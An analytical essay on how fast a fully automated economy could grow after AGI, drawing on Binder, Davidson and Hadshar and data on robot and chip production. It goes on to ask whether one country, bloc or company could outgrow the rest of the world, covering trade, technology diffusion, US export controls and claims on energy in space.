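The Von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy with the right mix of industries, and no present economy has that mix. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), Binder models the transition, first with a simple calculation. Investors spend a fraction f of GDP each year on a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it produces. If an economy needs κ dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the automated sector matches the old economy after

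t = (1/g) × ln(1 + κg/f)

years. With g = 0.6, κ = 3 and f = 13%, roughly the share of American GDP that now goes into buildings and equipment, t is 4.5 years. If investors spend only 0.1% of GDP, it is still only 12.5 years. The starting investment makes little difference because growth is exponential, and the last few doublings produce most of the capital. An actor could therefore begin with a small investment, if others did not start earlier or grow faster.

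The more detailed model covers 71 industries and keeps consumption from falling below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. If plants run around the clock, utility output doubles after 2.4 years, again by 3.8 years and again by 4.9 years. The first doubling takes 4.3 years if plants keep their current hours.

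With a half-year delay for all new capital and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, even with round-the-clock operation, and the second takes another 2.3 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% hardly helps, because the factories that make capital goods can't expand faster. Stripping houses and shops for parts would save a few months at most.

These times start from the day when machines can do every job, and they assume a planner who knows exactly where to invest. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for the same machine tools, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. But companies would probably have automated much of the economy before the last jobs went to machines, which would shorten the transition.

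### Older methods and faster energy

All the rates so far are for robots working in factories designed for people. In a later instalment of his series, Binder allows production methods to change, using only technology that exists or has existed. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from no longer building offices or providing payroll services for human staff. With realistic delays, this raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder trusts this improvement most. Firms could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since it makes little sense to design a machine to last 30 years when the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten years.

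An automated economy could often grow faster with methods from the 1940s than with modern ones. American companies have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed for each tonne of steel. As a result, the maximum growth rate if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. If robot labour costs 8% of today's wages, a mill with many workers and little machinery may again be the better investment. Choosing the best methods from five different years, together with the other changes, gives growth rates of up to about 1.8. But this estimate depends on comparing prices of goods that have changed greatly since 1947, so the lower end of Binder's range is safer.

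Energy is the tightest limit in these calculations. A solar panel takes time to produce as much energy as was used to make it, and an economy that relies on solar panels can't grow at a rate above one divided by that time. In the American tables, the time for solar generation is about 1.6 years, counting all inputs, so growth can't exceed 0.64 a year. The equivalent time for machine tools is about a month.

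Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. Binder describes a solar system designed to last one year, with thin films in place of heavy panels, and estimates that it could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, even counting storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After including factories and delays, he estimates that the system could double in about 16 days. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It is also a poor guide to how fast the rest of the economy could grow, because robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

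### The industrial explosion in three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe a similar process but expect it to speed up. They use "industrial explosion" to mean fast growth of physical production once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves. They expect it to start after AI can do most cognitive work, and to go more slowly than progress in AI because building a robot takes longer than copying a program.

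In their first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps through headsets, and physical output rises about tenfold. They estimate that the best manual workers are two to six times as productive as the average, and that AI could make most people nearly as productive as the best. Better-run firms would raise output further, and so would office workers who moved to manual jobs after losing theirs to AI, perhaps doubling the manual workforce.

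The tenfold estimate is probably too high for a quick gain, because better workers still need machines, materials and electricity. In Binder's model, running every American plant around the clock all year raises the growth rate by a factor of only 2.3, and doubling the electricity supply takes years even with full automation. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay also doubts that so many office workers would take manual jobs if they could live on benefits. Another thinks Davidson and Hadshar underestimate the gain, because the best workers may be far more than six times as good as the average.

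In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and start building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doubling would take about a year, although the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six. Binder's more detailed calculation supports the one-year figure, at least for an economy that has already finished the transition.

Growth then accelerates, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Judging by related industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. Any number of doublings would fit within six years, so some physical limit would have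 to end the acceleration.

The limit could come well before doubling times fell to a few days. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the number of robots must grow about 1,700-fold before the doubling time reaches one month. Starting from 5 million robots, that means more than 8 billion, and reaching one week would take about 700 billion. If the doubling time instead halved with every doubling, 260 million robots would be enough to reach one week. AI researchers could also find better designs before anyone built that many machines, which would make the experience of past industries a poor guide.

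The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build a wide range of things. Small objects are faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast such machines could copy themselves by looking at how fast animal populations grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks, so they conclude that doubling times of days or weeks are a reasonable limit.

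Commenters object that an animal's doubling time shows what is possible but doesn't set a limit, since evolution did not optimize for the fastest possible replication. That is correct, but the comparison may also overstate how fast an automated economy could double. A fruit fly eats sugar that plants have already made and produces only more fruit flies, while an industrial economy has to find its own energy and make everything from cranes to chips. Davidson and Hadshar accept that the machines would need to be complex enough to build all other machines, so they use animals with brains for the comparison and exclude bacteria, some of which double in hours.

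Duckweed, a water plant, can double in days using only sunlight, so no law of nature limits solar-powered growth to a slower pace. Another commenter argues that solar energy does rule out doubling in days, but the argument rests on today's panels, which take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Binder's ten-day design also suggests that faster doubling is possible. Doubling times of a few weeks therefore do not seem physically impossible, but nobody has shown that machines able to rebuild a whole economy could achieve them. The estimate that doubling would take about a year has much better support because it requires no new production technology beyond the automation itself.

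### What robot makers produce now

Current growth in robot production is far below these rates. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, finds that robot production has been doubling about every three years on average.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
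| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Factories still depend mainly on robotic arms, whose numbers are growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that pace, the number doubles every eight years.

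Humanoid production is growing much faster, but from a very small base. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 for the same six months and gives forecasts of 60,000 for the year and 500,000 for 2030.

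TechNode classes more than 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial, while Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, with only 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The categories may overlap, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer. Counterpoint Research's breakdown is more useful for this question because it separates robots that make or move goods from those used for entertainment. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes that the industry has shown it can build humanoids in large numbers, but not yet that they work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth buying.

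If robots became so useful that demand for them was almost unlimited, the first shortage would probably be of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's humanoid design needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 of these humanoids even if robot makers bought them all.

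This ceiling is about 30 times 2025 production, and it can rise because making reducers requires precise machining but no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 times the factory space of Tesla's Texas plant and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run the factories.

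Past emergencies give a rough idea of how fast production can expand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. Similar accelerations would give the established types of robot doubling times of 10 to 16 months. This roughly matches Binder's model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

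Replacing all the world's workers would take roughly 900 million robots. Building them would take 90 years at a constant 10 million a year, but less than seven if production started at that level and doubled every year. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe the start of an industrial explosion and are of little use for estimating its later speed.

### Whether chips would hold everything up

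Every robot also needs chips, and chip production may be harder to expand than gearbox production. Chip factories take years to build and depend on a few suppliers of extremely complex equipment, such as the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Some readers of Binder's series expect chip production to be the main bottleneck, if not for the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth.

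Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs, even if computing costs ten times as much as he assumes. If factories take a long time to build, investors can start more at once. But he has not studied chip-making in detail, and he concedes that a bottleneck inside a larger industry could be missing from his tables.

Even an input that accounts for only 0.5% of spending can stop production if nobody can get more of it. Input-output tables assume that an industry will expand in proportion to the investment it receives, but the critics doubt this.

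A better reply is that each chip could do more work. Suppose the physical economy doubles every year, while the world's stock of computing power doubles every three years. After three years, the economy is eight times as large but has only twice the computing power, or a quarter as much per unit of output. If the computing needed for a given AI ability halves every year, as in the estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite, it falls by a factor of eight over the same period. Slow chip production would then not stop growth as long as software kept improving at that pace. If software stopped improving, chips would become a bottleneck within a few doublings of the economy.

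### Two different disagreements about growth

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds predictions that AI will add anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Much of this range comes from disagreement about how much work AI will be able to do. A separate question is how fast the economy would grow if AI and robots could do all of it.

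According to Lichtenberg (2026), Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects companies to profitably automate only about 5% of tasks with AI in the near term. He expects this to raise productivity by 0.55% over ten years and GDP by 1% to 1.5%. Estimates of this kind calculate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks automated by the average saving on each, so his figures imply an average saving of about 11%.

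Acemoglu explained in a Fortune article (2024) that his share of tasks was so low because he excluded jobs that deal with the physical world, such as construction and cleaning, and mainly social jobs, such as psychiatry. He also thought that AI models were too unreliable for much of what remained. His forecast therefore contradicts the premise of Binder's calculation and does not test its conclusion. Binder criticises this kind of forecast for assuming that AI will stay as it was in 2023, an assumption that has held up poorly since. AI now writes most of the code at leading developers, for example, although robots that can do most physical work still do not exist.

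RAND, an American research institute, gives a middle estimate. In its simulations of 2025 to 2045, AI agents that can act and copy themselves could add 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth. Combined with ordinary growth of 2%, the economy would double in about 12 years.

People who accept full automation can still disagree about its effects. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine nine arguments against growth about ten times as fast as today's, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They find most of them inconclusive and consider such growth plausible, but think no one should be highly confident of it. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a later model that includes cautious investors and workers who change jobs slowly. After seeing the results, Epoch thought explosive growth could happen in more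 scenarios than it had expected.

A few tasks might still need people, which could limit total production. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This assumes that all of them could learn the remaining task. If only a fifth of the freed workers could, the limit would be just under fivefold. Binder also points out that his industrial economy doesn't need doctors, lawyers or babysitters, so only tasks in mining, construction and manufacturing could limit its growth.

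This reply works for physical output but not necessarily for GDP. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all final goods and services, weighted by what people spend on them. Suppose machine-made goods account for 30% of spending and grow at 0.6 a year, while everything else stands still. GDP then grows at 0.18 a year. If the goods become so cheap that they account for only 5% of spending, GDP growth falls to 0.03, even though the factories are multiplying as fast as before. An actor could therefore make most of the world's physical goods without receiving most of GWP. The effect would be weaker if owners kept spending most of their income on new factories, because these are also final goods.

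Growth might also slow because people don't want that much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for at least three doublings. After that, demand might come from governments competing for military power or from owners with very large projects, though they might also decide to stop. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the Von Neumann growth rate is a maximum that doesn't account for laws, wars or people's preferences.

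Economic data could show whether such growth had begun. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* compares indicators such as output growth with simulations based on their past behaviour, and counts a result as strong evidence if it is higher than at least 95% of the simulations. GDP might be slow to show the change. In Binder's transition, machinery and metals double within months while electricity takes years, so the first sign would probably be a sharp rise in orders for machine tools and steel.

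## Whether one country could outgrow all the others

If fully automated economies double about once a year, a country that automates early might eventually produce more than everyone else combined without buying or conquering anything. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in an August 2025 essay for Forethought. He sees it as a peaceful route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Davidson considers only the economics, not military action, and tentatively concludes that the leading country, meaning the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-organised effort to stop others from copying its technology.

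### Why a larger economy might pull away

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. American output is about eight times Britain's. If both doubled every 30 years, American output would still be about eight times Britain's a century from now. Davidson's argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises over time.

His simplest model has no trade and no copying, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. An economy of size Y grows at a rate kY, where k is the same for everyone, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. Its output then follows a hyperbola,

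Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and t is time in years.

Suppose one economy produces $30 trillion a year and another produces $20 trillion, with k set so that the first initially grows at 3% a year and the second at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 trillion | 3% | $20 trillion | 2% | 60% |
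| 10 | $43 trillion | 4.3% | $25 trillion | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | $75 trillion | 7.5% | $33 trillion | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | $300 trillion | 30% | $50 trillion | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | $3,000 trillion | 300% | $59 trillion | 5.9% | 98% |

The larger economy gains only nine points of share in the first 20 years, then 29 points in the next 13. According to the formula, its output becomes infinite after 33.3 years, so some physical limit has to stop the acceleration before then. The final gap depends on how fast growth has become when that happens.

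The smaller economy reaches $30 trillion after 16.7 years and stays 16.7 years behind the larger one, but both economies grow more and more over a period of that length. In a similar example from Davidson, a leader whose output is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much.

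The evidence that growth can accelerate comes mostly from the distant past. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that world output grew faster and faster over the last 10,000 years, although income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who produced more and had more ideas. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AGI and robots could restore it by letting a country use its output to make more labour.

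Maddison's estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* imply that growth in world output accelerated from 0.15% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.3% between 1500 and 1820, and to 4.9% between 1950 and 1973. Growth fell to 3% a year over the next 25 years.

When world growth speeds up, the largest country may not be the one that grows fastest. In 1500 China and India each produced about a quarter of world output, and Britain produced about 1%. Britain industrialised first, and by 1913 China's share had fallen to 9% and India's to under 8%.

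Size could matter more after automation, because a larger economy can fund more research and learns more from building more machines. But in Binder's calculations, which hold production methods fixed, an automated economy grows at the same rate whether it is large or small. Fully automated countries would then keep the same relative sizes, so the leader can pull away only by using better methods than the others have.

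### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If the United States has a quarter of GWP and the other countries trade with one another, they form an economy three times as large. In the model, that economy grows three times as fast, and the American share shrinks towards zero. A country therefore needs more than half of GWP to cut off the others and still outgrow them.

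Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way up from a quarter of GWP to a majority by striking good deals with one country at a time. A country that would become irrelevant without trade can't credibly threaten to stop trading, and the United States has not traded its way to a majority in the past hundred years. If it already had 60% of GWP, the threat would be credible, and it could refuse any deal that put its majority at risk.

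The 50% threshold also assumes that everyone else would cooperate fully. China, India, Russia and the European Union do not share their best technology with one another today. If the rest of the world split into two closed blocs with 30% of GWP each, a leader with 40% would outgrow both. The two blocs would have a strong reason to cooperate once they saw the leader pulling ahead, so 50% is a sensible but inexact threshold.

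### Could a leader pass half of world output?

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly go from producing a quarter of world output to producing more than half. His main evidence is Britain, whose share rose from about 1% to about 8% between 1500 and 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now roughly 1 to 3. If that ratio also grew eightfold, it would become 8 to 3, and the United States would produce just over 70% of world output. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

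Maddison's figures confirm the eightfold rise, but much of it came before the industrial revolution. Britain's share was 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820, 9.1% in 1870 and 8.3% in 1913. British output relative to the rest of the world grew by a factor of only 3.4 between 1700 and the peak in 1870, and by 1.8 between 1820 and 1870. Maddison also corrects for price differences between countries, so applying his multipliers to shares at purchasing power parity (PPP) is fairer. The IMF puts those shares at 14.6% for the United States and 19.6% for China in 2025.

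| Period of Britain's rise | Multiplier | US, from 25.5% at exchange rates | US, from 14.6% at PPP | China, from 19.6% at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1913 | 7.9 | 73% | 57% | 66% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 3.4 | 54% | 37% | 45% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.8 | 38% | 24% | 31% |

If the US share of world output grew by the same multiple as Britain's did over the whole four centuries, it would reach about 70%. But with the more reasonable starting date of 1700, it would barely pass half at exchange rates and fall well short of half at PPP. PPP is the better measure here because a country that plans to live without trade depends on what it can make at home. However, the British multiplier could be too low, because Britain's early lead was in a few industries such as textiles and iron, while AGI would apply to nearly all work.

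The United States after the Second World War came closer than any other modern country to producing most of the world's output. The World Economic Forum's *What's the nature of American power?* (2015) puts its share of world GDP at nearly half, while Nye's *Soft Power* puts it at more than a third. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018) gives 40% for 1960, 39% for 1970 and 26% for 1980. Maddison's figures are lower, at 27% for 1950 and 22% for 1973, probably because they correct for prices.

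None of these estimates puts the American share above half, even though the war had wrecked much of Europe's and Japan's industry. Nye calls the American lead artificial and says it was bound to shrink as the other countries recovered. The United States even helped them recover, preferring prosperous allies to a larger share of world output. The Dupuy Institute notes that the Marshall Plan was meant to restore the European economy because Washington wanted stable democracies there.

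A group of countries could pass half much more easily. Davidson calculates that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50% of GWP at market exchange rates, and their share is about 54% in October's forecasts for 2026. Shares are lower at PPP. By the IMF's figures, all 43 advanced economies together have 39.4%, or 43.6% with every country in emerging Europe except Russia. The bloc would need India, with 8.2%, to have a majority.

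### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The models treat output as a single good, but an economy needs many different goods, and no country makes all of them. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines for chip factories. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover ASML's technical knowledge before it could make more advanced chips.

Davidson replies that the leader could withstand the damage. If a country with a majority of GWP cut off trade and every country's output fell by two-thirds, the leader would still have its majority and still be on course to outgrow the rest. Its output would need 1.6 doublings to recover, which would take about 19 months if output doubles every year and seven weeks if it doubles every month. A leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, which Davidson considers more likely, or use the threat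 of withdrawal to get better terms.

This reply depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. If a leader with 60% of GWP lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost only a third, its share would fall to 43%, and the others would be on course to outgrow it. The United States might well lose more than China, whose companies make nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. Suppliers would have some bargaining power even if the leader never cut off trade. If a second country were six months behind in AI, ASML could turn down the leader's offer and wait for a better one, and it might get a large part of the gains in return for cooperating.

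### Why technology would spread

Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, the most convincing. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to those who did not develop it, by trade, copying, leaks or theft. The leader has to make discoveries, which is hard, while everyone else can copy them.

Every large economic lead of the past two centuries has ended because other countries copied the leader. In Maddison's figures, Germany's output overtook Britain's by 1913, and Britain's share of world output fell from 9.1% in 1870 to 3.3% in 1998. Japan's share rose from 3% in 1950 to 7.7% in 1973, largely because it adopted methods that others had invented. China's share rose from 4.6% in 1973 to 11.5% in 1998, and has grown by more than half since then.

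AI developers have struggled to keep their methods secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American companies' training techniques to make its R1 model, released in early 2025. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it, because the announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the amount of computing the model used to answer. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own systems on its answers. Spies and hackers steal some secrets, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

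Ordinary business could spread technology further than spying does. AI that can do any cognitive work is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad. In Davidson's scenario, American AI tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. For this reason, he expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the leading country, even if that country has a large lead in AI.

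The output of that factory counts towards German GDP, and the German government can tax it, whoever owns the AI. It is less certain who would get the profits, and Davidson leaves several possibilities open. A single American AI company might charge monopoly prices and bring most of the gain back to the United States, but if several companies competed, the German manufacturer might keep most of it. American companies could also use their profits to buy factories abroad, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy American products.

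A country that wants the largest share has to give up income. Suppose the United States could raise its output from $30 trillion to $60 trillion by keeping its AI at home, while the rest of the world stayed at $90 trillion. Selling the AI everywhere would instead raise American output to $80 trillion and foreign output to $240 trillion. Americans would be a third richer than if they had kept the AI at home, but their share of world output would be 25% instead of 40%.

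American companies would choose to sell abroad, because each sale benefits both buyer and seller. Foreign industry would also learn something from each sale, with little loss to the seller. To protect the US share of world output, the government would have to ban deals that both sides wanted, or make foreign countries pay for what they learned. Davidson thinks that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer, themselves included. He thinks it might still happen if a small group that had seized power ordered it, or if the United States and its allies agreed to exclude authoritarian countries.

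Technology would probably spread slowly to poor countries. A machine that costs $10,000 a year to run saves money if it replaces an American who earns $60,000, but not if it replaces a farm worker in Malawi who earns $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. A long delay would greatly widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but it would not give any one country a majority of world output. The advanced economies and China now produce 59% of world output at PPP. If they grew until everyone else's output was negligible, and kept their relative sizes, China would produce a third of world output and the United States a quarter.

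### What governments have done to slow diffusion

The White House has said that it wants the United States to pull ahead. In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which considers whether AI will repeat the Great Divergence, when industrialising countries left the rest of the world behind. The paper says the administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

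This is good evidence of what the administration wants, but it does little to show that the United States could outgrow the world. The paper does not cover AGI, and it collects estimates of AI's effect on GDP that range from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. It does show an American lead in spending. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, although Chinese public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The administration also hopes to achieve dominance through technology exports, which Davidson argues are one of the main ways a leader loses its lead.

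American policy towards China is much closer to what Davidson's argument requires. Since October 2023, American rules have barred the export of advanced AI chips to other countries if the chips are for a company headquartered in China. But the rules did not clearly cover renting access to the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies.

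The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also applies to linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among buildings. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At $275,000 for an eight-chip server, that is roughly $26 million of hardware, which is very little for a company that trains leading models.

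Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that under the rule, operators who already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and that an operator also needs one to train models for Chinese companies. Shipments of advanced chips to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil now generally require licences too.

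The rule might not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

These controls show that the United States will give up sales to hold back a rival. They also show how slowly governments work. Closing the rental gap took three years, during which an economy that doubled every year would have grown eightfold. The controls do not target most countries. The November rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that was never enforced. American companies can sell chips and AI to Germany or Japan much as before. This fits Davidson's scenario of a bloc that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries, but it does not help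 the United States outgrow its allies.

### What a head start is worth

When two countries follow the same growth path and one is h years ahead, the leader's output relative to the follower's is larger by a factor of

2^(h/T),

where T is the doubling time. At Binder's estimate of roughly one doubling a year, a two-year head start means four times the output.

| Doubling time | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a two-year lead |
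|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 17 million times |

If a leading country's output doubled every year and its technology did not spread, a two-year lead over everyone else would raise the American share of gross world product from 25.5% to 58%. A six-month lead would raise it to only 33%. To reach half, the United States would need a lead of about 1.5 doublings measured at exchange rates, or 2.5 at purchasing power parity (PPP). China would need about 2.3 doublings at exchange rates, or 2.0 at PPP.

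The present American lead in AI is probably too short for the United States to outgrow all other countries. The best Chinese models are only some months behind, despite years of chip controls. If the two countries automated their economies that same number of months apart, and output then doubled every year, neither would get near a majority of world output. A lead of a few months would decide the outcome only if output doubled every month or two, and there is much less evidence that whole economies could grow that fast.

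The country with the best AI models may also not be the first to automate. The United States could have the best AI while China had more factories, robot makers and engineers to put it to use. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might develop AGI later but still expand their industry faster, because they can direct a whole economy towards building factories. This would be another advantage for China.

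The podcast also suggests that producing twice as much as a rival could mean a technological lead of 30 years, because economies have taken that long to double. The comparison works if the extra output comes from better technology. A country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories would have twice as many weapons, but they would be no more advanced.

### Whether people could copy what better AI designs

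Some people think Davidson overrates diffusion, because human engineers may be unable to copy what far more capable AI designs. Engineers need months or years to take a foreign product apart, understand it and start making their own. If the leader's technology were improving a hundred times faster than technology does now, every copy would be long out of date by the time it appeared. Some designs might depend on principles that no human understands. Leaks could also become rarer, since AI systems would do the secret work and a government could monitor them more closely than it could monitor thousands of employees.

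This argument's strength depends on how long copying takes compared with how fast the leader improves. Suppose copying takes a year. The leader's latest machines will be twice as productive as the copies if their productivity doubles every year, and 4,096 times as productive if it doubles every month. But a copier with its own good AI might need only a tenth of the time, or about five weeks. Even with monthly doublings, the leader's latest machines would then be only 2.3 times as productive as the copies.

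The leading country is safe from copying only if other countries lack good AI. In Davidson's default scenario they have it, because American companies sell it to them. AI that speeds up invention should then speed up copying too, since people copying an invention start with a working example.

The leading country would have its best chance during a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI software, without more chips. A six-month lead might then mean a huge difference in ability, and the leader would have every reason to keep its best systems at home. But software progress must slow eventually, and other countries would then catch up. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader would have to build most of the world's useful physical capital before they did. If its factories doubled every year, six months would be too short for even one doubling.

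### The precedent for later splits

Davidson's last objection is that some members of a winning bloc could then outgrow the rest. If 100 people each control 1% of GWP, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of the 26 can do it again. If this continues, the bloc shrinks to eight people, then five, then three, then two, who each have half of the world economy.

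Someone who can't predict which side of each split he will be on has a 2% chance of ending up with half of GWP and a 98% chance of losing nearly everything. His expected share is still the 1% he started with. Most people would refuse such a gamble, so they would not join the first bloc if they foresaw the later splits.

Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop them. People do take such risks when they join coups. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and its members might expect that no smaller group would have a similar cause to unite around. AI might allow countries to make promises that they can't break. And if the leader is a single country, its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government power the most convincing.

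The argument from government power holds for a single country but not for an alliance, and an alliance is more likely to reach a majority of world output. The United States already produces about 48% of the output of Davidson's group of allies at exchange rates. If AI raised American output by just over a tenth relative to theirs, the United States would produce more than half of the group's total and could in principle go on to outgrow its allies. European governments would therefore have good reason to ask for guarantees before they helped to shut out China, such as control over some essential supplies, which they already have in one case through ASML.

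### Unclaimed resources in space

Davidson's second argument does not require superexponential growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that learned to collect the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings. If one country took nearly all of that energy, the others would be left with a tiny part of the total.

It is unclear whether one country could collect so much of the energy in space. If a country with 60% of world output built 60% of the equipment in space, it would collect 60% of the energy, and its share of output would stay the same. To increase its share, it would need some advantage from arriving first.

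For example, suppose that two countries start equally large space programmes two years apart, and that each programme doubles every year until no sunlight is left to claim. The first country ends up with 80% of the sunlight. If the programmes doubled every month, it would get almost all of it. This assumes that the second country doesn't try to stop the first. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure other countries with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, but they would have to trust that promise for as long as the leader was stronger.

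Space matters more as a way to keep a lead. Suppose that better technology has given the United States 90% of GWP, but eventually nothing important is left to invent and the other countries catch up. If output then depended on sunlight, each country's share would drift towards its share of the earth's surface. The United States has only about 6% of the land, so its 90% share would not last.

If the United States had claimed 90% of the sun's energy while it was ahead, other countries could learn everything it knew and still have only a tenth of the energy to use. A country that has gained a lead some other way can therefore make it permanent by taking resources in proportion to its output, even if arriving first gives it no advantage. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it has no means of enforcing this against a country that ignores it.

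## Whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world

A company trying to outgrow everyone else would start much further behind than a country. The largest companies each produce 0.1% to 0.4% of GWP. For one of them to reach half, the ratio of its output to everyone else's would have to rise 250-fold to 1,000-fold. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether any small group could outgrow the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected their blog posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself very quickly.

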